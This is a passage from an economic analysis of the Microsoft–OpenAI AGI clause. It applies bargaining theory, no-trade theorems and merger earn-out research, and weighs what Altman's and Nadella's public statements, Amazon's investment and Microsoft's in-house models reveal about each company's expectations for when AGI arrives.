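At h = 0.05, the same price makes sense if a post-AGI year was worth $28.5 billion:

(1.47 × 1) + (1.15 × 28.5) ≈ 34

The same price can fit hazard rates that differ fourfold if the value of a post-AGI year differs roughly threefold. Economists call this an identification problem because many combinations of the two unknowns fit the one observed price.

The sceptic can consistently put the higher value on AGI, because someone who thinks AGI is very hard may expect the first company to build it to have no rivals for years. Someone who expects AGI within about five years may also expect Google and Anthropic to reach it at around the same time, which would make OpenAI's version one of several.

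In practice, outsiders don't have even that one price. OpenAI listed eleven changes in October 2025 and put a dollar figure on only one of them, the Azure purchase. It also valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent at about $135 billion, so each percentage point was worth about $5 billion. Seven percentage points of OpenAI's shares could have covered the $34 billion in the example, and the companies' bankers disagreed about OpenAI's value by far more than that amount.

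### How bargaining moves the terms

Even a known price would partly reflect how badly each side needed a deal. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should each expect to get when they can gain by cooperating but have to agree on how. His answer is the deal that maximizes

(Microsoft's result − its outside option) × (OpenAI's result − its outside option),

to put it in terms of this contract. An outside option is what a party would have if the negotiation failed.

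Nash derived the formula from a few conditions. The parties don't settle for a deal if another would be better for both. Removing deals they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. He also assumed that they were equally skilled at bargaining and knew each other's preferences. If each party values every dollar equally, the product of their gains is largest when both make the same profit compared with no deal.

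Suppose the October agreement gave the companies $100 billion to divide, and that without it Microsoft would have had $30 billion and OpenAI $20 billion. If they split the other $50 billion equally, Microsoft would get $55 billion in total and OpenAI $45 billion. Now suppose the SoftBank deadline reduced what OpenAI would have had without the agreement to $10 billion. Microsoft would then get $60 billion and OpenAI $40 billion. Microsoft could take its extra $5 billion as longer rights to OpenAI's models, even though neither company had changed its mind about when AGI will arrive.

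Fear of losing the deal has a similar effect. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises the risk that the talks collapse. The more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. Nash's formula gives the same result. Suppose neither side has an outside option, Microsoft values every dollar equally, and OpenAI values x billion dollars at √x, so its first billion matters much more than its last. The product √x × (100 − x) is largest when x is about 33, so OpenAI gets a third of the $100 billion instead of half. OpenAI was probably the more risk-averse side in 2025, because its recapitalization and funding were at stake.

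Impatience also affects how much each side gets. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyzes bargainers who take turns making offers and settle either because they lose value by waiting or because the talks might break down. In both cases, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. The side that loses more from delay gets less. For example, if OpenAI lost 2 percent of the deal's value with each month of delay and Microsoft lost 1 percent, and offers followed one another quickly, Microsoft would get about two-thirds of the value.

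A package deal can hide what each term was worth. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack swap possessions without using money. The best bargain is the one with the largest product of their gains, and in it Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. The ball helps compensate Jack for a pen, a toy and a knife, which Bill values highly. With the ball included, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Without it, they gain 14 and 4, for a product of 56. Anyone who saw only the ball change hands would wrongly conclude that Jack valued it more than Bill did.

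Money makes such swaps unnecessary, because each item can go to whoever values it more and a payment can compensate the other party. Microsoft and OpenAI could compensate each other in much the same way by adjusting the shareholding and the Azure order. Microsoft therefore probably valued the post-AGI rights more than OpenAI valued keeping them. But that value depends on both how likely AGI was and how useful the rights would be.

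### Trading on different beliefs

People can also trade because they disagree about the future. A ticket that pays $10 billion if AGI arrives by the end of 2032 is worth about $3.0 billion to someone who believes h is 0.05 and $7.6 billion to someone who believes it is 0.20, ignoring interest. If the first person sells it to the second for $5 billion, both expect to profit.

The 2019 contract fits this pattern. If Microsoft was sceptical about AGI, it would have expected to lose little by giving up post-AGI rights, and OpenAI would have been glad to keep them.

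In 2025, however, Microsoft bought post-AGI rights back. If this were purely a bet on when AGI would arrive, Microsoft would have to expect it sooner than OpenAI did, but in public their positions were the reverse. Even if Microsoft had become less sceptical since 2019, that would not by itself explain the purchase. If its estimate of the yearly chance of AGI had risen from 2 percent to 10 percent, but OpenAI's was 20 percent, OpenAI should still have wanted more for the rights than Microsoft was willing to pay.

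The puzzle disappears if the rights were worth more to Microsoft than they cost OpenAI. Suppose Microsoft believed h = 0.05 and OpenAI believed h = 0.20. Microsoft then expected to receive 1.15 post-AGI years, while OpenAI expected to give away 3.37. Both could gain if each year was worth more than about 2.9 times as much to Microsoft as it cost OpenAI (3.37 / 1.15).

The rights could be worth three times as much to Microsoft as they cost OpenAI. Without them, Microsoft might have had to rebuild Copilot around another company's models, while OpenAI could license a model to Microsoft and keep selling it to everyone else. But a post-AGI model might be so valuable that Microsoft's competing use of it would cost OpenAI nearly as much as Microsoft gained. Then the reversed beliefs would be an obstacle to the trade, and OpenAI would have needed another reason to agree, such as Microsoft's approval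 of the recapitalization.

### Why open disagreement is hard to sustain

A deeper objection to treating the contract as a bet is that if each company knew the other disagreed, it should have asked what the other knew. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same prior beliefs, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

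The two people don't have to share their evidence. In a passage reproduced by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. If OpenAI still thinks AGI is close after hearing that Microsoft disagrees, Microsoft should suspect that OpenAI has seen convincing evidence and change its own estimate. OpenAI should learn from Microsoft's doubts in the same way.

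Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to trade. They illustrate the problem with a one-dollar bet, presented here as a bet on whether AGI comes early or late. Chance selects a signal from 1 to 5, with the following joint probabilities:

| Signal | AGI early | AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
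| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Anna wins the dollar if AGI comes early, and Ben wins it if AGI comes late. The signal is a whole number from 1 to 5. Anna can tell only whether it is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and Ben can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}.

Suppose the signal is 3. Anna knows that it is 3 or 4, so she considers early AGI twice as likely as late AGI (0.20 against 0.10). Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, so he considers late AGI twice as likely as early AGI. If they don't think any further, both accept the bet.

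But Ben would refuse if the signal were 1, because early AGI would then be four times as likely. So if Anna sees 1–2 and Ben accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for Anna, and she should refuse. She also refuses at 5. Ben can work this out, so if he sees 4–5 and Anna accepts, he knows the signal is 4, which is bad for him, and he should refuse too. Anna, who actually sees 3–4, realizes that Ben will accept only at 3, where the odds are even. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she turns the bet down.

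The general theorem says that new private information can't by itself lead risk-averse traders to trade, under three main conditions:

- they have already made every trade that would benefit them all
- they agree on how to interpret evidence
- it is common knowledge that the proposed trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone

Milgrom and Stokey mention that another economist calls this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke that he would not join any club that would accept him as a member.

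The first condition clearly did not hold in October 2025. The companies were also negotiating the recapitalization, cloud supply and Microsoft's own AGI work, so they could gain from a deal without disagreeing about anything. The theorem therefore does not rule out a deal.

The second condition is doubtful. OpenAI might see an impressive benchmark result as a step towards AGI, while Nadella, who preferred to look at economic growth, might see only a good test score. Aumann's stricter assumption of identical prior beliefs is even less likely to hold for a technology with no track record.

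Signing the contract made it common knowledge that both companies accepted it, but not when each expected AGI to arrive. Each had a commercial reason to exaggerate or play down its expectations in public, so neither could simply take the other's word for them. Aumann's theorem therefore would not have implied that their estimates would match.

The no-trade argument still gave Microsoft a reason for caution. OpenAI knew its own research best, so if it was willing to sell post-AGI rights at a modest price, Microsoft should have taken that as evidence that AGI was further away than it had thought. This evidence was weaker than usual because Microsoft's research rights gave it access to OpenAI's methods and internal models.

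### Bargaining when beliefs differ

*Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, by Yildiz, drops the assumption that the parties start with the same beliefs and lets each be openly optimistic about its bargaining position. This optimism can delay a deal. For example, two people are dividing a dollar that will be worth 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Each is certain of making tomorrow's offer, which the other would have to accept, so each demands at least 70 cents today. Together they demand at least $1.40, which is more than the dollar available, so they wait until tomorrow.

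With more time, the same optimism leads to an immediate deal. This happens, for example, if the dollar lasts four days and loses 30 percent of its value each day, and each person is always sure that they will make all the remaining offers.

1. On day 4, whoever makes the offer takes everything.
2. On day 3, each expects to take the whole dollar on day 4, so they can't agree.
3. On day 2, each knows that day 3 will be wasted and values waiting until day 4 at 49 percent of a day-2 dollar (0.7 × 0.7). The person making the offer can therefore give the other 49 percent and keep 51.
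4. On day 1, each expects to get that 51 percent tomorrow, which is worth about 36 cents today. Together they want only 72 cents, so they agree at once.

Under the general theorem, the two sides settle immediately if both will clearly remain optimistic for long enough. They have little to gain by waiting until tomorrow if both will still be stubbornly optimistic then.

Yildiz sets limits on this result, several of which apply to Microsoft and OpenAI. The optimism has to be about shares of a future agreement. A party that is optimistic about an outside option it expects to take may still wait. For instance, OpenAI might have hoped to declare AGI under the old contract. The parties' beliefs also have to be common knowledge, since otherwise each may delay to look confident.

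Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* shows that learning can also delay agreement, because each side may hold out in the expectation that events will change the other's mind. OpenAI could have hoped that its next model would convince Microsoft that AGI was near, while Microsoft could have hoped that the same model would disappoint. The dispute over OpenAI's valuation could easily account for the roughly ten months the companies took to reach a final agreement after OpenAI announced the recapitalization, so the delay is weak evidence for this explanation.

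Companies that disagree about when AGI will arrive can still reach a deal by making payments depend on its arrival. Yildiz, in *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, finds that an immediate deal is always a possible outcome if the parties can arrange every efficient division of the risk. A revenue share that stops at AGI is one way to divide it. The later a company expects AGI, the more years of payments it expects, and the two companies can sign without agreeing on a date.

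### Earn-outs in company acquisitions

Buyers and sellers of companies use the same technique. In some biotechnology mergers, for example, part of the price depends on a drug's approval. Such a payment is called an earn-out, and it can also depend on other targets, such as sales. *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that among 2025 deals with earn-outs or similar payments, the median contingent share of the price was 39 percent in deals below $10 million and about 20 percent in deals above $500 million.

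*Earnouts in mergers and acquisitions* (Dahlen, 2024) reviews 64 papers that together tested 71 possible explanations for when companies use earn-outs. The most consistent findings are that earn-outs are more common when the target is privately owned or in an industry with heavy research spending, where buyers find it hard to judge a company's value. By analogy, the AGI condition suggests that Microsoft and OpenAI found the future hard to price, not that they thought AGI was close.

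One theory is that sellers accept earn-outs to show confidence. A seller who knows that a drug works should accept being paid only if it is approved, while a seller with doubts should insist on cash upfront. If this were generally true, an outsider could take OpenAI's willingness to keep paying until AGI as a sign that it expected AGI soon.

Quinn (2013), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, tested the theory that sellers use earn-outs to signal good news that only they know. If the theory were right, buyers should have raised their estimates of the earn-outs' value as they got to know the business. US accounting rules require buyers to publish these estimates, which averaged 70 percent of the maximum payment at the time of the acquisition. After two years, the average had fallen to 53 percent, counting amounts already paid. Quinn concludes that earn-outs mostly deal with uncertainty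 that both sides share.

Quinn acknowledges that the economy was weak during the period, which could have lowered the estimates even if some sellers did know more. The results also varied by industry, and estimates for pharmaceutical and chemical companies hardly changed over the two years. Still, Quinn's evidence gives little support for treating a seller's acceptance of a contingent payment as proof of confidence.

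Sellers often receive much less than the maximum earn-out. SRS Acquiom's *2025 Claims Info Sheet* (2025) puts the average at 21 cents for each dollar of possible earn-out payments, and 19 cents for biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies. The figure was about 50 cents in deals where the seller received anything. It was 67 cents in partly successful deals with more than $50 million paid upfront, according to SRS Acquiom's *2026 M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026).

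Sellers may accept these odds because an earn-out can work like a lottery ticket, a possibility Quinn mentions. The earn-out costs the seller little if the buyer would not have paid more upfront. In October 2025, OpenAI could have viewed the AGI condition on its revenue share the same way. Keeping the condition gave OpenAI a chance to stop paying early, even if it thought the chance was small.

Earn-outs can also have purposes unrelated to the odds. Kohers and Ang (2000), in *Earnouts in Mergers*, found that they reduce the buyer's risk of overpaying but also serve as retention bonuses for valuable employees. Cain, Denis and Denis (2011), in *Earnouts*, found wide variation in their size, length and performance measures. A large earn-out might therefore mean that the buyer has doubts about the target or badly wants the founders to stay.

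It also matters which party controls progress toward the target. When Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, it promised up to $2.35 billion for reaching regulatory and sales milestones. The expected route to regulatory approval then became unavailable, and the sellers complained that Johnson & Johnson had not pursued another one. A lower court awarded them more than $1 billion. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the Delaware Supreme Court partly reversed the ruling in January 2026 because a general duty of good faith could not give the sellers protections they had failed to negotiate.

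Johnson & Johnson controlled the business and saved money if it missed the milestones, whereas OpenAI controlled the technology and would have saved money by reaching AGI. In both cases, the value of the condition depends on how much the two sides trust each other and how well the contract protects them. Whatever Microsoft gave up to weaken the AGI condition may therefore reflect distrust of OpenAI's board more than a view about when AGI would arrive.

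### Evidence that would identify the companies' beliefs

Rejected offers would help, because they put limits on what a company believed. Suppose someone offered OpenAI a fee in return for a promise to pay $1 billion if AGI arrived by the end of 2030. If OpenAI refused a final offer of $200 million but accepted $300 million, it presumably put the chance between 20 and 30 percent, ignoring interest and its dislike of risk. The model converts this into a hazard rate between 0.043 and 0.069:

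h = −ln(1 − probability) / 5.18

The payment would have to depend on something OpenAI didn't control. If it depended on OpenAI's own declaration, OpenAI could take the fee and never declare AGI. The offer would also have to be final, since negotiators often refuse a good price in the hope of a better one.

Separate prices for the terms in the October agreement would be of limited use for estimating h. Suppose the companies had priced post-AGI rights through 2030 and through 2032 separately. If every post-AGI year were worth the same amount, that amount would cancel out of the ratio of the two prices, which would then depend only on h. But the shorter rights would cost 54 percent as much as the longer ones at h = 0.05 and 58 percent as much at h = 0.20, so an outsider could tell the two beliefs apart only if the companies had set their prices very precisely.

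A fixed cash payment avoids this problem because everyone knows what it is worth. The payment should depend on AGI alone, unlike the reported condition on Amazon's investment, which a public offering could also have met.

The drug company Sanofi came closer to a public price when it bought Genzyme in 2011. As Quinn describes, the sellers received a tradable right to as much as $14 a share: $1 for meeting production targets, $1 for the approval of a drug called Lemtrada, and $12 in four steps as sales grew. Because the right was traded, its price gave a running estimate of what Sanofi would have to pay. But one security covered all six payments, so its price alone could not distinguish the chance of approval from the chance of high sales, whereas a separate security for each payment would have made that possible.

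Microsoft and OpenAI issued nothing similar, so the best evidence is probably in their private files. A board paper that gave AGI a probability for each year would answer the question directly if the company had used the same figures to decide what to offer. Successive drafts of the agreement could also help, especially if two differed only in the end date of the post-AGI rights and the size of Microsoft's stake.

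## What Microsoft and OpenAI said and did about AGI dates

In public, Altman has consistently given earlier dates for AGI than Nadella has. But the two men rarely meant the same thing by AGI, and each usually had a commercial reason to prefer the date he gave. Their companies' spending is harder to fake than public statements, though it also had purposes unrelated to AGI.

### Altman before the October 2025 agreement

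In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person, which is a higher bar than OpenAI's definition of AGI. Two thousand days after the essay's publication is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032, the month Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models expire. The match is probably a coincidence, since "a few thousand" could just as well mean four thousand. OpenAI was about to close a large funding round, and investors pay more for a company that might build superintelligence within a decade.

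Altman was more specific in January 2025, when he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He roughly defined AGI as a system that can do what very skilled people in important jobs can do. That definition is easier to meet than the contract's, which requires the system to outperform people at most work. If "probably" means a better than even chance within four years, it implies an annual hazard rate above about 0.17, close to the 0.20 in the earlier model for someone who expects AGI fairly soon.

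The same month, Altman wrote in a blog post called *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to the recapitalization it had announced days earlier, and a confident forecast from its chief executive made the old contract look riskier for Microsoft. Altman therefore had a reason to make the claim whether or not he believed it.

In August 2025, a month before the two companies signed their memorandum, Altman told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term. On a livestream on 28 October, the day of the agreement, he gave dates for two narrower OpenAI goals, an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that OpenAI might completely fail to meet them. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, also described the goal of an AI "intern", according to Deep News' *Sam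 Altman's Expanding Empire*, a retelling of a Forbes profile.

An automated researcher would not necessarily be AGI, because research is a small part of economically valuable work. But if it sped up OpenAI's progress as much as Altman hoped, AGI could have followed well before the end of 2032. The goals therefore suggest that when OpenAI granted Microsoft post-AGI rights, its management saw a real possibility that Microsoft would have them for several years. On the same livestream, Altman also explained why OpenAI needed $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, which would be hard to justify without rapid progress.

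### Nadella's higher bar

Nadella made his best-known remark about the AGI clause in 2023, a few months after Microsoft's $10 billion investment. When Wired asked him about the clause, he said that "all bets are off" if AI becomes superintelligent. He was describing an event so large that nobody would care much about a commercial contract. The contract required much less, since a system that outperformed people at most paid work could end Microsoft's rights while the licence still mattered to Microsoft's shareholders.

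Nadella's February 2025 benchmark, 10 percent annual growth in the world economy, also set a high bar. At that rate the economy doubles in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent, which is closer to its recent growth. Nadella gave no date for reaching 10 percent. He was negotiating with OpenAI at the time, and a test that no laboratory could pass on its own suited Microsoft because OpenAI could declare AGI.

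On Microsoft's earnings call of 29 October 2025, the day after the agreement, he told investors that he did not expect anyone to achieve AGI, as the contract defined it, any time soon. He explained that AI's abilities were uneven and would remain so even as models improved. This is better evidence than his remarks about superintelligence or growth, because it is about the event that would have changed Microsoft's rights. It was also what shareholders wanted to hear, since verified AGI would have cost Microsoft money.

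In the BG2 interview that week, Gerstner asked Altman and Nadella whether they worried about having to call in the expert panel within two or three years. Altman said that it was good to have a process and that he expected the technology to take some surprising turns, and Nadella agreed. They had just signed the agreement, so neither had much to gain from arguing about dates in front of the other.

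Nadella also testified in the Musk trial in May 2026. Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft's Role in OpenAI-Musk Showdown*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that he said Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company. He recalled worrying in 2023 that Altman or his team might join Google or start a competitor. That worry is a reason to want long-lasting rights to OpenAI's technology, regardless of when AGI is expected. Redmondmag's account contains no forecast of AGI, and Nadella was defending Microsoft against Musk's claims.

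Suleyman, Microsoft's other senior AI executive, has been less sceptical than Nadella. In December 2024, he told The Verge that AGI was plausible within five to seven years, though it could take ten. He meant a system that could learn to perform well in any setting where people do, including physical work. Five to seven years would be late 2029 to late 2031, before the end date that Microsoft later negotiated. In February 2026, he told the Financial Times that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Suleyman had his own reason for optimism, since he was building Microsoft's own models and had to attract researchers and computing power.

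### "Basically" AGI

The disagreement between the two chief executives became public on 3 February 2026, when Forbes published a profile of Altman, printed as *The Alchemist of AI* (2026). Altman told the magazine, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days after the remark, he told Forbes that he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though not a big one. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) reproduces both statements.

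The retraction gives no date either. If OpenAI needed five more such breakthroughs, AGI would be two and a half years away at a rate of two a year, or ten years away at a rate of one every two years.

Altman did not say which definition he was using. OpenAI was weeks from announcing a record funding round, so appearing close to its goal was useful. But under the October terms, a literal claim to have reached that goal would have given Microsoft and reporters reason to ask why OpenAI had not submitted the claim to the panel.

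When Forbes asked Nadella about Altman's first remark, he said he did not think they were "anywhere close to AGI", as quoted in *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship*. According to Deep News, he laughed and added that it was not for Altman or him to declare. This was only partly right, since the October agreement still left the declaration to OpenAI. Nadella also had a reason to disagree, because Microsoft would have lost its revenue share if the panel had sided with Altman.

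### Altman's answer to CNBC

Three and a half weeks later, on 27 February 2026, Altman linked his expectations to the design of OpenAI's contracts. He was on CNBC with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, to announce Amazon's investment. The presenter, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked whether the new deals had anything like the AGI terms in the Microsoft contract.

In CNBC's transcript *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026), Altman first declined to give a timeline for AGI and pointed out that people define it in different ways. Pressed about the contracts, he acknowledged that Microsoft's had an AGI term. He then said that OpenAI was not making new deals that stop when it reaches AGI, "given that we think it's like a near term thing now".

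In this answer, the head of one company stated a belief and gave it as the reason for a contract term, so an outsider does not have to infer the belief from the contract. At the time, the term was in force in one deal and absent from another. No other public statement by either company links a belief to a contract term so directly.

His reasoning makes sense for a long contract. Amazon's cloud arm had just agreed to an expansion worth $100 billion over eight years, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. Suppose that deal had ended at AGI. In the earlier model, its expected length in years would have been

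(1 − exp(−8h)) / h

| Annual hazard rate | Expected length of an eight-year deal that stops at AGI | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.20 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 0.50 | 2.0 years | 6.0 years |

A supplier that thinks AGI is far off can expect to lose little by accepting such a clause, and this was apparently Microsoft's position in 2019. If both sides think AGI is two years away on average, the clause removes three quarters of the deal. Amazon would have to build data centers without knowing whether OpenAI would still be a customer when they opened. OpenAI would lose a supplier just when it wanted to run its first AGI for customers.

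The absence of an AGI clause can therefore be a sign that a company expects AGI soon, which makes the April 2026 amendment harder to interpret. Considering the payments alone, the later OpenAI expected AGI, the more attractive it was to give up the AGI condition. But by Altman's reasoning on CNBC, OpenAI might also have wanted to remove AGI from its contracts because AGI was close and the uncertainty was interfering with business.

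But Altman's answer is weaker evidence than it first appears. "Near term" could mean one year or five, and he had just refused to narrow it down. He was speaking without notes on a day when OpenAI announced $110 billion of new funding, and his answer helped him with investors, who like to hear that AGI is near and that it will not cancel their contracts. Amazon might also have refused a stopping clause even if everyone thought AGI was 20 years away, because OpenAI needed its money. In that case, OpenAI would have made the same deal without the belief that Altman gave as the reason for it.

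### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon promised OpenAI $15 billion by the end of March 2026 and another $35 billion later. The Information's *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* reported that only the $35 billion was conditional on a public offering or AGI. The report appeared two days before the announcement, while the terms were still under negotiation. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to The Manila Times' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026).

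The signed terms confirm half of this. Amazon disclosed in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with US securities regulators, that it had to buy the remaining shares once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon did not mention AGI. It published the underlying letter, *Equity Commitment* (2026), but blacked out the definition of the "Mandatory Funding Event" that would trigger the purchase. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) still described the alternative to a listing as a technological milestone.

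GeekWire reads too much into Altman's CNBC answer when it takes it as a signal that the milestone was not AGI. Altman ruled out new deals that stop at AGI, but an AGI condition here would have released $35 billion from Amazon, so OpenAI could have accepted one without contradicting anything he said.

The letter's timing rules are a better clue to what the milestone was. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the milestone, and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. These deadlines suit an event with a clear date, such as a sales figure, a benchmark score or a panel's verdict, but would work badly for AGI under the Charter's definition alone. Nobody could say what day a system began to outperform people at most economically valuable work. If the milestone was AGI, the companies probably attached a more measurable test to it.

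The letter's expiry date was 31 December 2028. Even if the milestone was AGI, that date would not show that the companies expected AGI by then. The chance of AGI between the signing and the end of 2028 is about 13 percent at an annual hazard rate of 0.05 and 43 percent at 0.20. OpenAI would have wanted the milestone at either probability, because it gave the company a second way to collect the money if it chose not to go public.

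Amazon paid without waiting for either trigger. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a public offering, but it had not decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while", Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reports. The draft filing did not oblige Amazon to buy, because under the letter a planned listing would have required payment only after OpenAI had also filed its papers publicly.

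A Financial Times report, summarized in Chinese in *500亿美元投资都完成* (Zhang Yaqi, 2026), states that OpenAI had neither gone public nor achieved the technological breakthrough when it received the last of the money. The instalments support this, because a milestone would have required Amazon to buy all the shares at once, unless regulators allowed it only some of them. Amazon apparently used the right it had from the start to buy any part of the shares at any time "in its sole discretion", so it did not need to waive the condition.

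PYMNTS, citing The Information, notes that Amazon gave no reason for paying early. According to Zhang, people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. This suggests Amazon's motive was access to OpenAI's products. The payment is not evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI in July, or that Amazon thought it was about to.

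### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft, meanwhile, was preparing to depend less on OpenAI. The October agreement had lifted the bar on its AGI work, which allowed it to train much larger models. On 15 October 2026 it announced that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion at a time. Microsoft trained it for 38 days on about 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

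*Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Suleyman told staff MAI-Base-2 beat the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the computing power. He based the comparison on private tests of how well the models predict patterns, and Microsoft published no benchmark results. MAI-Base-2 was still in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra six weeks earlier, so even if Suleyman was right, Microsoft had caught up with an older OpenAI model.

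The training run was cheap protection against losing OpenAI's technology. It used about 14.6 million chip-hours (16,000 chips × 38 days × 24 hours). At an assumed $4 an hour, that is $58 million, or 0.05 percent of the $116 billion that Microsoft spent on capital projects in its 2026 fiscal year. Salaries, data and failed experiments would raise the figure, perhaps many times over. But even at $5 billion, a capable in-house model would be worth having if it reduced the expected cost of rebuilding Copilot in 2033 by more than that.

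Microsoft would therefore have wanted its own models under almost any forecast. If it expected AGI in 2028, it might have feared that OpenAI would keep its best systems to itself. Even if it expected no AGI before 2040, it would lose its licence at the end of 2032. Suleyman had said in 2025 that reaching the frontier would take several years, so it would not have been sensible to wait until the licence had nearly expired.

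Microsoft could also save money in the meantime. In July 2026 Hood called using a wider range of models "a margin improvement opportunity". Ehsan explains that each time Microsoft's own model answers a request in Copilot, the company keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a partner. This applies more clearly when the model replaces one of Anthropic's, because Microsoft can use OpenAI's models without royalties. Any saving from replacing OpenAI's models would have to come mainly from lower computing costs.

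Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had been "set free" to pursue its own frontier models. This suggests that the old restrictions had held back a project he already wanted, so the timing of MAI-Base-2 is weak evidence of whether Microsoft had changed its mind about AGI.

### Whether OpenAI has declared AGI

OpenAI appears never to have formally declared AGI. While the October terms were in force, Altman came close in the Forbes profile but withdrew the claim within days. OpenAI spoke more freely after the April amendment. On the day it announced its draft filing for a public offering, Altman published a vision of the economy after AGI, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don't expect market debut to be imminent*. In September, OpenAI made its claims about Astra, and Brockman said that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger. By then Amazon had also paid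 in full, so his remark would have been true even if AGI had been the hidden milestone in Amazon's letter.

OpenAI's tone may have changed for two reasons. Astra was much stronger than anything OpenAI had released in February, so the claim was easier to defend. Making the claim had also become less risky. Before April, a serious claim could have led to a dispute with Microsoft over billions of dollars and a rejection by the panel, but by September it could lead only to an argument about words. OpenAI's silence before April is therefore weak evidence that it thought AGI was far away, and its confidence in September is weak evidence that it would have taken Astra to the panel.

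### Outside forecasts

Forecasters without a stake in the contract generally expected AGI later than Altman did. In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, was that the first general AI system would arrive in the early 2030s. To count, a system has to pass a demanding conversation test and assemble a model car, among other things. A company could build a commercially transformative system that wouldn't count because it couldn't assemble the car.

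If an outsider in October 2025 gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2032, a constant hazard rate would be h = 0.097 per year, roughly midway between the sceptic's 0.05 and the 0.17 implied by Altman's remark to Bloomberg. The same forecast gives a 39 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030, when Microsoft's research rights were due to expire. Post-AGI rights through 2032 were therefore worth negotiating over even on an ordinary forecast made without inside knowledge.

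AI researchers had been more cautious. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the survey asked instead about fully automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The change in wording moved the forecast by 69 years, far more than any gap between Altman's and Nadella's public statements.

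## Four explanations of the October 2025 terms

Microsoft may have wanted rights to post-AGI models because it thought AGI could arrive before 2032, or because it feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Two other explanations of the October 2025 agreement are that OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to recapitalize and that a vague AGI clause was a liability for both companies. Neither depends on when the companies expected AGI. More than one of the four explanations can be true. Most of the published arguments for them come from journalists and bloggers rather than economists or legal scholars.

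### AGI before 2032

Microsoft and OpenAI settled which of Microsoft's rights would survive AGI. That effort would make sense if both thought AGI had a serious chance of arriving by 2032, since companies don't usually bargain for months over something they consider worthless.

Fast Company's *What you can learn about the potential for AGI* suggests that the date mattered more in 2025 than in 2019 because generative AI had improved faster than expected and Microsoft had far more money at stake. The faster progress made the timing of AGI a contentious part of the contract.

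Field makes a similar point in The Verge, writing that AI developers had spent months hinting that AGI could arrive soon. For example, Field cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had predicted that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. Field also argues that the agreement put OpenAI under more pressure to reach AGI, because Microsoft could now use OpenAI's confidential methods to pursue AGI itself or partner with a competitor such as Anthropic.

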